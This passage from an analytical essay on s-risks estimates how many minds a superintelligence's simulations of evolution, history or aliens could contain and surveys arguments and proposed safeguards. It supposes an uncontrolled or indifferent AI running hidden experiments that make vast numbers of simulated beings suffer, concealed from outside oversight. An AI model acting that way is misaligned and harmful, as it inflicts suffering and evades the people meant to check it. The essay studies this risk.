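For evolution, the lower number of lives includes only vertebrates, and the higher one adds insects and nematodes. Simulating an alien civilization takes almost the same amount of computation as re-running evolution, because the civilization's own history adds little to the total.

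The number of lives can be misleading, because most of the animals die young. With very simple neurons, a year of re-running evolution would produce about 3,000 times as many vertebrate lives as a year of replaying history would produce human lives, but only about five times as many years of experience. If insects are conscious, it would produce about 40,000 times as many years of experience.

The most detailed run may include more than evolution needs. Lloyd and Reilly (2025), in *Natural Intelligence*, estimate that life on Earth has performed 10^50 to 10^52 molecular operations, such as making or breaking a chemical bond. The run takes 4 × 10^50 to 4 × 10^51 arithmetic operations, or roughly one for each of those molecular operations. Yet in the human body, the firing of neurons and synapses accounts for at most a few percent of molecular operations.

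### Three inputs that change the answer

The number of human minds that a computer can run at once in real time is

f × C / c

where C is its speed, f is the share of its time that the AI gives to experiments, and c is the number of operations per second that one mind needs.

Nobody knows c. Joe Carlsmith's report for the grantmaker Coefficient Giving estimates 10^13 to 10^17 for matching what the brain can do, and *Estimating the Scale of Digital Minds* (2026) uses his preferred figure of 10^15. *The Cognitive Kardashev Scale* (2026) uses 10^16, but warns that a computer with that speed would not necessarily reproduce a human mind. Copying a brain might take far more. Zanichelli and colleagues cite 10^15 to 10^30, depending on how much biological detail a faithful copy needs.

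| Share of a planetary computer | Operations per second for one mind | Minds at once |
|---|---|---|
| All | 10^15 | 10^27 |
| All | 10^17 | 10^25 |
| One millionth | 10^17 | 10^19 |
| All | 10^30 | 10^12 |
| One millionth | 10^30 | 1 million |
| Any | Any, if computation cannot produce consciousness | 0 |

Even at 10^30 operations per second for each mind, the whole computer could run more than a hundred times as many people as are alive today. If it spent only a millionth of its time on the experiments, it could run about as many people as live in one large city.

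With a fixed amount of computation, running the minds faster would not increase the total amount of experience. Shulman and Bostrom (2020), in *Sharing the World with Digital Minds*, expect that digital minds could think at least thousands of times faster than humans, and perhaps millions. 10^19 minds running a million times faster than real time use as much computation as 10^25 running in real time, and together they live through the same number of years. Shulman and Bostrom also leave open whether an exact copy of a mind is a new person or the same person running twice, so there could be fewer people than running programs.

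The third input is which creatures to count. In a re-run of evolution, this choice changes the number of lives by a factor of a million. If no program on an ordinary computer can be conscious, the number is zero for every experiment. It is also zero if the AI uses only models too coarse to contain minds.

Doubt about whether simulated brains are conscious lowers the expected number of minds, but it doesn't make a medium-sized number more likely. Someone who thinks there is a 10% chance that such brains are conscious should expect 10^24 minds on average from a computer that runs 10^25 of them, although the actual number would be either 10^25 or zero.

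### Why a large capacity is not a forecast

An AI that could replay history two trillion times a year might have no reason to do so, because each extra run adds less information than the one before. Suppose it wants to know how often societies like medieval Europe's industrialize. As in the road-toll forecast, the standard error after n independent runs is at most 0.5/√n, so halving it takes four times as many runs.

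The AI can work out when to stop if it knows how much an error would cost. Suppose the cost grows with the square of the error, and being wrong by 100 percentage points would be as bad as losing the computing time for V runs. The expected cost of the remaining error is then at most V/(4n), and the runs themselves cost n. The total,

V/(4n) + n

is smallest when n = √V / 2. If V is a trillion, which is about six months of the planetary computer's time at 15 millionths of a second per run, the AI should stop after 500,000 runs. These take 7.5 seconds and give an error of about 0.07 percentage points. If each run became a million times cheaper, the best number of runs would increase only a thousandfold.

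The AI might stop even earlier if its simulations share a mistake, such as a wrong estimate of medieval harvests. Suppose this mistake alone shifts the answer by one percentage point. After 2,500 runs, the random error is also one point, and the typical combined error is √(1² + 1²), or about 1.4 points. After 250,000 runs, the combined error is 1.005 points, and more runs cannot bring it below one. The AI would learn more by looking for better evidence about harvests.

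The experiment could be large even with diminishing returns. Half a million replays, each containing the roughly 100 billion human lives there have been so far, would contain 5 × 10^16 lives. An AI might also need many more runs to study a rare outcome. To estimate the chance of something that happens in one history in a trillion to within about 10%, it would need 100 trillion ordinary runs, unless it could use importance sampling.

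The AI might also have many questions. Thirty yes-or-no changes to the starting conditions can combine in about a billion ways, and running each combination 500,000 times would take the planetary computer up to 240 years. The AI could avoid most of these runs by simulating a sample of the combinations and using a statistical model to predict the results of the rest.

The stopping rule also assumes that the AI has a better use for its computer. If the hardware would otherwise sit idle, another run uses up almost nothing but energy, so even a tiny gain in accuracy could justify it. An AI whose only goal was maximum certainty about one answer might never stop. The number of runs therefore depends on the AI's other goals, which nobody can calculate from the speed of its computer.

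Computer speed could be the tighter limit on detailed re-runs of evolution. Ten thousand runs would take a planetary computer about five weeks with very simple neurons and 120 years with Hodgkin-Huxley neurons. With many compartments per neuron, they would take between 120,000 and 1.2 million years. An AI with only one such computer would have to use simpler neurons or do far fewer runs, even if it would still learn something from every run.

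## Why these experiments were counted as a risk of vast suffering

Tomasik's 2011 essay, which he revised until 2019, lists simulations as one of four ways that spreading through space could multiply suffering. The other three are people carrying wild animals to other planets, computers running useful programs that happen to feel pain, and something nobody has thought of yet, which might be the worst source. Tomasik argued that the simulators would not have to be cruel, since even an AI that wanted only to make paperclips would need to do science and might experiment on sentient creatures to do it.

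Gloor made the idea part of AI safety in 2016 by asking how much suffering different failures to control AI would cause. His examples included ancestor simulations run by an uncontrolled AI, wars between AIs, and worker programs that suffer. In each case, he noted, the suffering comes from something the AI builds as a means to its goals, and an AI with no preference against suffering would create suffering minds for even the slightest benefit.

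A year later, Sotala and Gloor described several pathways to mind crime. One is indifference, in which the AI's builders fail to give it human values, so it places no value on avoiding suffering. Another is anthropocentrism, in which the builders get the AI to care about humans, or minds sufficiently like theirs, but nothing else. In a third, every living person gets a planet or galaxy to run as they like, with no rules about what they may simulate there.

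Baumann's *A typology of s-risks* (2018) sorts risks of vast suffering by cause. Agential s-risks come from someone who wants to cause harm, and natural ones arise without any powerful agent. Incidental s-risks are side effects of pursuing some other goal efficiently, and Baumann counts suffering that is "instrumental for information gain" among them. DiGiovanni uses the same categories and classes detailed simulations of evolution as incidental.

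The idea has since appeared in general surveys of AI risk. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) warns that simulations of evolution could create "millions of suffering beings". That figure is much too small for an s-risk, but a single faithful simulation would contain trillions of times as many animals.

### Why nobody outside might notice

Because mind crime can happen entirely inside a computer, an AI could run any of these experiments while treating the people outside well. Those people would easily notice a planetary computer, but they could not tell from any computer's size, power use or heat whether it was simulating a famine or the weather.

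Simulated victims could not call for help, and deleting them would leave no bodies. Outsiders might also have no time to intervene, because a planetary computer could replay all of human history in 15 millionths of a second or less. Bostrom and Shulman warn that digital minds could be "helplessly and invisibly created", imprisoned and killed inside a computer, and suggest that such minds may need something like child protective services.

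Even people who knew about the simulations might not worry about them. Caviola and Saad (2025) surveyed 67 experts for *Futures with Digital Minds*, and the experts broadly expected the public to underestimate how much digital minds could suffer or flourish.

### The argument and its five premises

The case for treating these experiments as an s-risk depends on five premises:

1. A superintelligence gains something useful from the runs.
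2. The useful runs are detailed enough to contain minds.
3. Those minds suffer on balance, or suffer in large numbers.
4. The AI does not care enough to prevent it.
5. The scale is astronomical.

All five have to be true of the same experiment. If each had an 80% chance of being true given the ones before it, the chance that all five are true would be about 33%. At 50% each, it would be about 3%.

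Learning how common rivals are and what they want could be useful to almost any AI that plans to expand into space, while replaying the industrial revolution would be useful to far fewer. The AI also has to give up whatever else it could have done with the computer, and Gloor points out that how much this matters depends on its goals. A paperclip maximizer can always turn more matter into paperclips, so it may spare little for research. An AI that wants only to protect one paperclip, or to keep its own reward signal high, has almost no other use for a galaxy's resources and can devote a great deal of them to research into possible threats.

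Even a maximizer might run these simulations despite the computing power they require. Suppose the AI had enough matter for 100 billion planetary computers and used a trillionth of it for simulations, enough for a tenth of one planetary computer. That could re-run evolution 10,000 times in about a year, if the simulated neurons were very simple.

The premise that the runs contain minds is weakest for test populations, because language models and ordinary statistics already predict many survey answers without copying anyone's brain. It is stronger for evolution, because selection has to act on what animals do. The AI therefore has to simulate some kind of working nervous system, although nobody knows how simple it could be. For alien civilizations, the AI also has no records from which to learn a simpler way to predict behavior.

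Anyone who denies that ordinary computers can be conscious will reject the premise in every case.

Sotala and Gloor distinguish three bad outcomes. In an astronomical suffering outcome, some fraction of a huge population suffers terribly, and the suffering of that fraction alone far exceeds all the suffering in Earth's history. In a net suffering outcome, more people have mostly unhappy lives than mostly happy ones at some point in time. In a pan-generational net suffering outcome, mostly unhappy lives outnumber mostly happy ones among everyone who will ever live.

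An s-risk requires only vast suffering, so re-running evolution could be one even if wild animals enjoy more than they suffer, which is disputed. The balance does affect how bad the outcome would be, because a classical utilitarian, who adds up happiness and subtracts suffering, might accept terrible suffering if it came with greater happiness.

The amount of suffering in a test population depends on what the AI is studying, and could range from none in a study of how people choose a holiday to a great deal in a study of how they respond to torture. Simulations of evolution or history would contain suffering whatever the AI was studying, because hunger, injury and fear affect the course of both.

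An AI that cared about no one would have no moral objection to any of the experiments. An AI that cared only about humans would protect simulated people, if it recognized them as human, but could still simulate hundreds of millions of years of fish being eaten. It might also see nothing wrong with simulating intelligent aliens who were nothing like us. The experiments on animals and aliens could therefore go ahead even if the AI's builders had solved most of the alignment problem.

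Even an AI that cared about all suffering might still cause it if it cared more about something else. Sotala and Gloor cite Bostrom's estimate that each second of delay in colonizing space loses 10^14 potential lives. A utilitarian AI that took this literally might use a method that causes suffering because a painless one would take longer to develop. Gloor suggests that an AI willing to compromise with people who prioritize preventing suffering could run fewer or coarser simulations. He thinks this and other precautions might prevent most of the instrumental suffering while giving up at most about 15% of the happiness the AI could otherwise create.

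Sotala and Gloor's definition of a risk of astronomical suffering requires vastly more suffering than there has been on Earth so far. One faithful re-run of evolution would contain about as much suffering as Earth's history, so a thousand runs would contain about a thousand times as much. If the simulated neurons were very simple, a planetary computer could finish the thousand runs in three and a half days. The comparison holds whether or not insects can feel pain, because their suffering would count in both the simulations and Earth's history.

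The human experiments are much smaller. If about 10^15 vertebrates have been alive at any time over the past 500 million years, vertebrates have lived 5 × 10^23 years in total. All humans so far have lived about 5 × 10^12. The AI would have to replay human history 100 billion times to match the vertebrate total, and 8,000 times as often if insects count. The 500,000 replays that might answer one historical question would contain only 1/200,000 as many years of life as vertebrates have lived. They would therefore contain less suffering unless an average year of human life contained at least 200,000 times as much suffering as an average year in the life of a fish.

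Bostrom's trillion test subjects would fall even further short. If they each lived for a year, the AI would have to repeat the experiment 500 billion times to match the vertebrates. A planetary computer could do that in 17 days or less, but it is hard to think of a question about human psychology that would require so many repetitions.

These results depend on how s-risk is defined. Baumann requires only that an s-risk exceed current suffering by several orders of magnitude, and uses this to explain why factory farming does not qualify. If "current" means what animals and people suffer in one year, the baseline is about 10^15 years of vertebrate life. The 500,000 replays contain 2.5 × 10^18 years of human life, 2,500 times the baseline, so they could qualify. One experiment on a trillion people still could not qualify unless those people suffered far more intensely than animals normally do.

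The table compares the experiments. Its last row uses years of life as a rough substitute for suffering, which nobody can measure.

| | Test population | Replay of human history | Re-run of evolution | Alien civilizations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What the AI gains | Predictions about people, often available more cheaply | Knowledge of what might have happened, and of AIs that humans might build | How often intelligence evolves | How many rivals exist and what they want |
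| Does it need minds? | Rarely for totals, perhaps for individuals | Perhaps only for a few important people | Probably some kind of animal brain | Probably, and perhaps minds like ours too |
| Source of suffering | Whatever the AI does to its subjects | Hunger, disease and war | Early death, predation and hunger | The same as for evolution and history |
| Would an AI that cares only about humans run it? | Probably not | Probably not, unless it left the people unconscious | Yes, at least up to the first humans | Yes |
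| Runs needed to equal past vertebrate life on Earth | 500 billion, with a trillion people for a year each | 100 billion | 1 | About 1, if animals evolve as they did on Earth |

The argument is therefore strongest for evolution and aliens, although Bostrom's best-known example is about humans. The alien case also has the widest range of possible suffering. Billions of failed runs might contain none if most planets never get beyond microbes, but they could contain billions of times as much as Earth's history if animals are common and civilizations are rare.

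### What the published probabilities measure

Saad's estimates imply about a 45% chance of conscious simulations in large numbers. If such simulations become feasible, he estimates about a 60% chance that people will intentionally run them on a large scale.

These judgements concern only whether the simulations will exist, and Saad does not say how likely the minds in them are to suffer. His threshold is also far below the scale of an s-risk, because thousands of simulations with tens of thousands of minds each could contain as few as ten million minds, roughly the population of one large city.

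Tomasik estimated a 70% chance that, if humans or their descendants colonize space, they will cause more suffering than they reduce. His main reason is that living things on planets use very little of their stars' energy. Earth receives about one part in two billion of the Sun's light, so a civilization that used all of it could match the suffering on Earth even if its computations contained, on average, a two-billionth as much suffering per unit of energy as Earth does. But the 70% covers every source of suffering, including wild animals on new planets, and doesn't account for happiness or any compromise between people with different values. It also includes outcomes in which suffering increases only slightly, so it isn't an estimate of the probability of an s-risk.

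Caviola and Saad surveyed experts in February and March 2025. The median expert gave a 90% chance that digital minds, meaning computer systems with subjective experience, are possible in principle, and a 65% chance that someone will create one by 2100. The experts also rated the expected collective welfare of all digital minds ten years after the first one, on a scale where 1 is strongly negative, 4 is neutral and 7 is strongly positive. The median rating was 5, and about 20% of the experts expected collective welfare to be negative overall.

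Respondents who expected positive welfare mentioned that designers could build minds to be happy and that the minds might be able to modify themselves. Those who expected negative welfare mentioned neglect, mistreatment and suffering during training. Caviola and Saad warn that their sample probably contains too many people who consider digital minds likely or important.

The survey is only weak evidence about the experiments. Participants were told to assume that the first digital mind would be a machine-learning system created by 2040, and to consider only minds with at least roughly a typical human's capacity for welfare. The second instruction excludes almost every animal in a re-run of evolution. The scale also measures the balance of good and bad experiences, so a positive answer is compatible with an enormous amount of suffering.

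*Estimating the Scale of Digital Minds* helps explain why people worry about simulations they do not consider likely. In its most typical projections up to 2050, most digital minds are consumer products such as virtual friends. Participants in simulations matter much more to the average, because a few unlikely scenarios contain huge numbers of them. A 1% chance of 10^25 minds adds far more to an average than near certainty of ten billion. The average therefore depends heavily on a small probability that nobody knows how to estimate.

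### Would efficiency remove the suffering?

Sotala and Gloor discuss Ben West's argument that people who cause suffering are usually "not evil, just lazy". Factory farms exist because they produce meat cheaply, and meat grown from cells could replace them if it cost even less. Similarly, a superintelligence might find a way to get the same information without simulating anyone who suffers.

*From cacophony to hierarchy* summarizes the work of the philosopher Thomas Metzinger, who has identified four conditions that a system must meet to suffer. It has to be conscious, have a model of itself, have states that feel bad, and fail to recognize that its self-model is only a model. An engineer who could reliably remove any one of these would prevent the suffering without having to solve the whole problem of consciousness. But a faithful copy of a human meets all four conditions, and simulated animals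 could evolve any of them that helped them survive.

West accepts that the desire for efficiency could also produce suffering, for example in game worlds full of sentient characters. His argument is fairly convincing for forecasts about human populations, where the most efficient methods probably contain no minds. It is weaker for simulations of evolution, which may need to include pain or something that works like it. Even if shortcuts removed 99% of the suffering from each run, 10,000 runs would still contain a hundred times as much suffering as Earth's history.

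### Could happy minds make up for it?

Shulman has argued that most of the future's happiness and suffering might come from matter arranged to produce as much of one or the other as possible per unit of energy. If pleasure and pain take the same amount of energy to produce, and slightly more agents want to create pleasure than pain, there will be more happiness than suffering overall. Suffering in an AI's experiments might then be a tiny part of the total.

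This requires someone to create the happiness. Sotala and Gloor note that if one AI without compassion controls everything, it may prevent anyone from doing so. An indifferent AI has a reason to run useful experiments but no reason to create vast numbers of happy minds. The simulated creatures might have good lives, but only if the conditions the AI was studying happened to allow it.

People also disagree about whether happiness elsewhere can compensate for agony. Classical utilitarians think enough happiness can. Others hold that no amount of happiness makes up for torture, or that creating happy people matters less than sparing people misery. Shulman's argument is some reason to doubt that suffering would dominate the future, but it doesn't make astronomical suffering any less likely.

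### Would an aligned AI refrain?

Sotala and Gloor expect research on giving AIs human values to reduce the danger, because most people do not want astronomical suffering. An aligned superintelligence should avoid mind crime and could stop others from committing it. This is the most direct reply to the concern, which depends on the AI being willing to let the minds suffer.

DiGiovanni doubts that ordinary human values are enough to prevent such suffering. People kill about 70 billion land animals a year for meat, and many prefer to leave wild nature alone. An AI that copied these attitudes might care about simulated people but accept the suffering of simulated prey as part of nature. Better alignment could also give a cruel ruler more reliable control over an AI, or leave an AI with values that are almost right but contain a disastrous mistake. DiGiovanni describes a bug at OpenAI that made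 a language model maximize the outputs people had rated poorly instead of minimizing them.

Sotala and Gloor therefore recommend fallback goals, simpler and less ambitious aims that would take over if an AI's main goal failed some safety check. They warn against making "reduce suffering" the fallback, because rival AIs could then control the AI by threatening to create suffering. A ban on detailed simulations would avoid that problem, but the AI would need a test, like the proposed nonperson predicate, to tell which programs the ban covered.

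Alignment would probably prevent the worst experiments on humans, but it would protect simulated animals only if whoever chose the AI's values had thought to include them.

### Rules modelled on animal research

*The Interests of Digital Minds* (Bostrom, 2018) suggests that researchers who work with some kinds of digital creature could follow rules like those for animal experiments. In the United Kingdom, any project that experiments on living vertebrates or cephalopods (such as octopuses) needs a licence, and the application must weigh the project's harms against its benefits. The staff need personal licences, and the laboratory needs its own licence and an ethical review body.

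Researchers must also follow the "three Rs", which apply quite naturally to simulations:

- **Replacement** means avoiding animals where possible. An AI forecasting how many families will leave a town could use statistics instead of simulated people.
- **Reduction** means getting similar information from fewer animals. An AI could stop once more runs would add little, or concentrate on the rare paths that lead to intelligence.
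- **Refinement** means reducing pain and improving living conditions. An AI could switch off the brains of simulated animals that were certain to die without affecting which genes survived.

Simulations could also help with replacement in real laboratories. Saad suggests testing on simulated animals that are unconscious or have only positive experiences.

Bostrom admits that we may not know whether a program is conscious, but thinks this is a reason to take precautions, especially ones that take little effort. He compares going ahead without them to exterminators releasing poison into a sealed building after hearing what might be knocking from inside.

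Bostrom and Shulman go further than the three Rs. They say digital minds that are morally comparable to animals should have the protections those animals ought to have, which are greater than those farmed animals have now. They also say designers should try to ensure that digital minds spend an overwhelming share of their time above the point where good experiences balance bad ones, and never fall far below it. A faithful re-run of evolution could hardly meet this standard, but a committee applying the three Rs might still approve one if it considered the knowledge valuable enough and saw no gentler way to get it.

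They also recommend that large AI organizations make someone responsible for the interests of digital minds, and that developers store enough information to reconstruct their most advanced AIs later. They suggest spending about 0.1% of the cost of running an AI on this storage. If the same rule covered simulated people, the end of an experiment would be less like death for them, though storage would not undo their past suffering.

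In 2023 Bostrom and Shulman thought it was too early to ask for government regulation. Two years later, Caviola and Saad knew of no government with a plan for digital minds. The experts they surveyed were divided on whether it would be good to ban the creation of digital minds until 2040, but leaned slightly in favour. Supporters wanted time to prepare, while opponents worried that a ban would delay the first digital minds until more was at stake.

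*Cognitive Digital Twins* (2026) identifies a gap in rules for research. As part of their normal work, companies, clinics and governments can simulate how employees, patients or voters will react. By not calling this research, they can avoid the duties that apply to experiments on people. The paper proposes that high-risk simulations be reviewed in proportion to their risk. It is concerned with the real people whom these systems model, but the same gap could leave simulated people unprotected. For example, a rule that covered only scientific experiments would not apply to a superintelligence that ran simulations to plan a war or a negotiation.

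A superintelligence outside human control would not apply for a licence, but rules adopted earlier could still influence what its builders taught it to care about. Bostrom and Shulman similarly argue that one AI developer might become very powerful, and that it would then matter a great deal whether that developer had already thought about the welfare of digital minds.
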